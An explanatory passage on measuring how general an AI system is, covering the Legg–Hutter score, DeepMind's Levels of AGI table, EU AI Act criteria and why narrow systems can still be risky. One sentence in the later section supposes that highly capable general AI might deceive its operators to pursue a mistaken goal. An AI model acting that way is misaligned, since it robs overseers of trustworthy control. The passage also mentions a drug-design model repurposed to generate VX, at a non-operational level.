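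Programs that always answered with the same letter had low capability, and all but one had low generality. The exception always answered "a", which happened to be the solution to a few easy problems.

Capability and generality can also vary independently. Among 496 people who took a maze test, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was only 0.03, and about 13 percent had a normalised generality below 0. In a separate test with simple reinforcement-learning environments, Q-learning programs had about the same capability as people but higher generality. So a simple learner can score higher than people on a particular set of tasks even when the metric is designed to isolate breadth.

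A tester still has to choose the tasks and define their difficulty, and these choices affect the result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers. The most general program was a type of decision tree when they measured a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belong to another species, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, when they measured it by the number of conditions needed to classify the flower. AlphaFold might have a high generality on a list of protein tasks ranked by difficulty, but it would not on a list of everyday tasks.

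The formula itself is easy to get wrong. Dhar and colleagues argue that tests of AI should measure generality instead of intelligence, but they first define generality as average performance over a set of tasks. That is the kind of number they go on to criticise for hiding differences between systems. They then give a formula for spread that they attribute to the 2021 paper, but theirs measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty:

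S² = ∫ (h − average h)² · ψ(h) dh

Under this version, an agent that solves every task from level 0 to level 10 has a spread of 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. A specialist that solves only the tasks between levels 90 and 92 has a spread of 0.82 and a generality of 1.2, so it counts as about eleven times as general. Under the original formula, the first agent's generality is infinite and the specialist's is about 0.05.

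### What developers and regulators call narrow

In practice, people classify AI systems by the tasks they perform, not by a total score. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes the best-known scheme, which is a table. Its rows rank performance, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", mostly by comparison with skilled adults. Its two columns are "Narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

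AlphaFold appears in the table as "Superhuman Narrow AI", the highest level of performance in the narrow column. Deep Blue is one level lower. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT is in the general column, but only at "Emerging", the lowest level of AI. Because performance and generality are rated separately, AlphaFold can be classed as both excellent and narrow, which no single score can show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same classification, with AlphaFold as an example of superhuman performance on one task.

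Attaching a table learner to AlphaFold would not move AlphaFold into the general column. The proposal calls for tests based on real tasks that people value, and few people would value guessing coin tosses. The table learner does acquire new skills in a minimal sense, but only over a narrow range of tasks.

The table has no sharp boundary between its columns. The proposal leaves open which tasks should count, how many a general system must master, and whether any are required. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the table, finds that existing tests still do not cover the full range of human cognition.

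Models that cover a whole field are hard to classify as narrow or broad. Aurora's forecasts of air, sea and storms fit the phrase "set of tasks", so it is presumably narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Aurora would belong there if pollution and ocean waves count as separate domains rather than parts of one.

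Genewein and colleagues also relied on tasks, rather than an estimate of Υ, to rule out AlphaFold as a superintelligence. They reserve that word for systems that are superhuman across virtually all domains of human interest. They describe their use of the Legg–Hutter score as "not literal" and see no need for an exact threshold.

European regulators use more practical criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set two criteria. The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria is still not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples of a model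 outside the category is a model trained specifically to simulate weather patterns or physical systems.

Evo 2's training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each letter of training data. That is well above the threshold, but the model generates DNA, not language or images, so it does not meet the rough test. The Commission treats the test only as an indication, so failing it does not alone settle the model's legal status.

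### A low score does not mean low risk

Whether a system is narrow matters most for proposals that would permit narrow systems and restrict general ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and for building other kinds of AI instead. Its glossary, in the section *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, defines narrow AI as a system that is trained for a specific task or family of tasks and cannot transfer what it has learned, and lists AlphaFold as an example. The definition doesn't mention a score, and there are good reasons not to replace it with one.

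An environment's weight in Υ depends on the length of the program that describes it, not on how much harm a skill in it could do. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a drug-design program that normally penalised toxicity. When the researchers made it reward toxicity, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. In an environment that scores such molecules, changing a single minus sign may be enough to reward poisons rather than medicines. The two environments would then have almost the same weight, and skill in either would add almost nothing to a specialist's score.

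Υ also scores the system as an agent that acts alone, so a low score is little evidence of what a person could do with it. AlphaFold does nothing until someone queries it, but a person who uses a specialist model supplies the goal, the plan and the laboratory. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* concludes that the risks from narrow systems probably come more from human actions, such as misuse, than from the systems themselves.

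A general AI agent can also use a specialist as a tool. If a language model learned to run a program that designs toxic molecules, it could become much more dangerous, but by the earlier estimates for scientific domains, its Υ would barely increase. Conversely, a limit on Υ could permit AlphaFold alone but forbid its combination with the table learner, even though the learner adds no identifiable danger.

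There are still reasons to treat general systems differently. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* links the most extreme risks to the top two levels of general AI, where a system might outperform its operators on many tasks and deceive them to achieve a mistaken goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that we need to know how general an AI agent is to forecast its impact, since an agent that is general and can pursue complex goals could replace human labour in some fields. These arguments support restrictions on broad, capable systems, but they do not show that a narrow system is safe.

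The risk of a narrow system has to be judged by what it can do in its own domain. Evo 2's developers took this approach when they left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, to make it harder to design a dangerous virus with the model.
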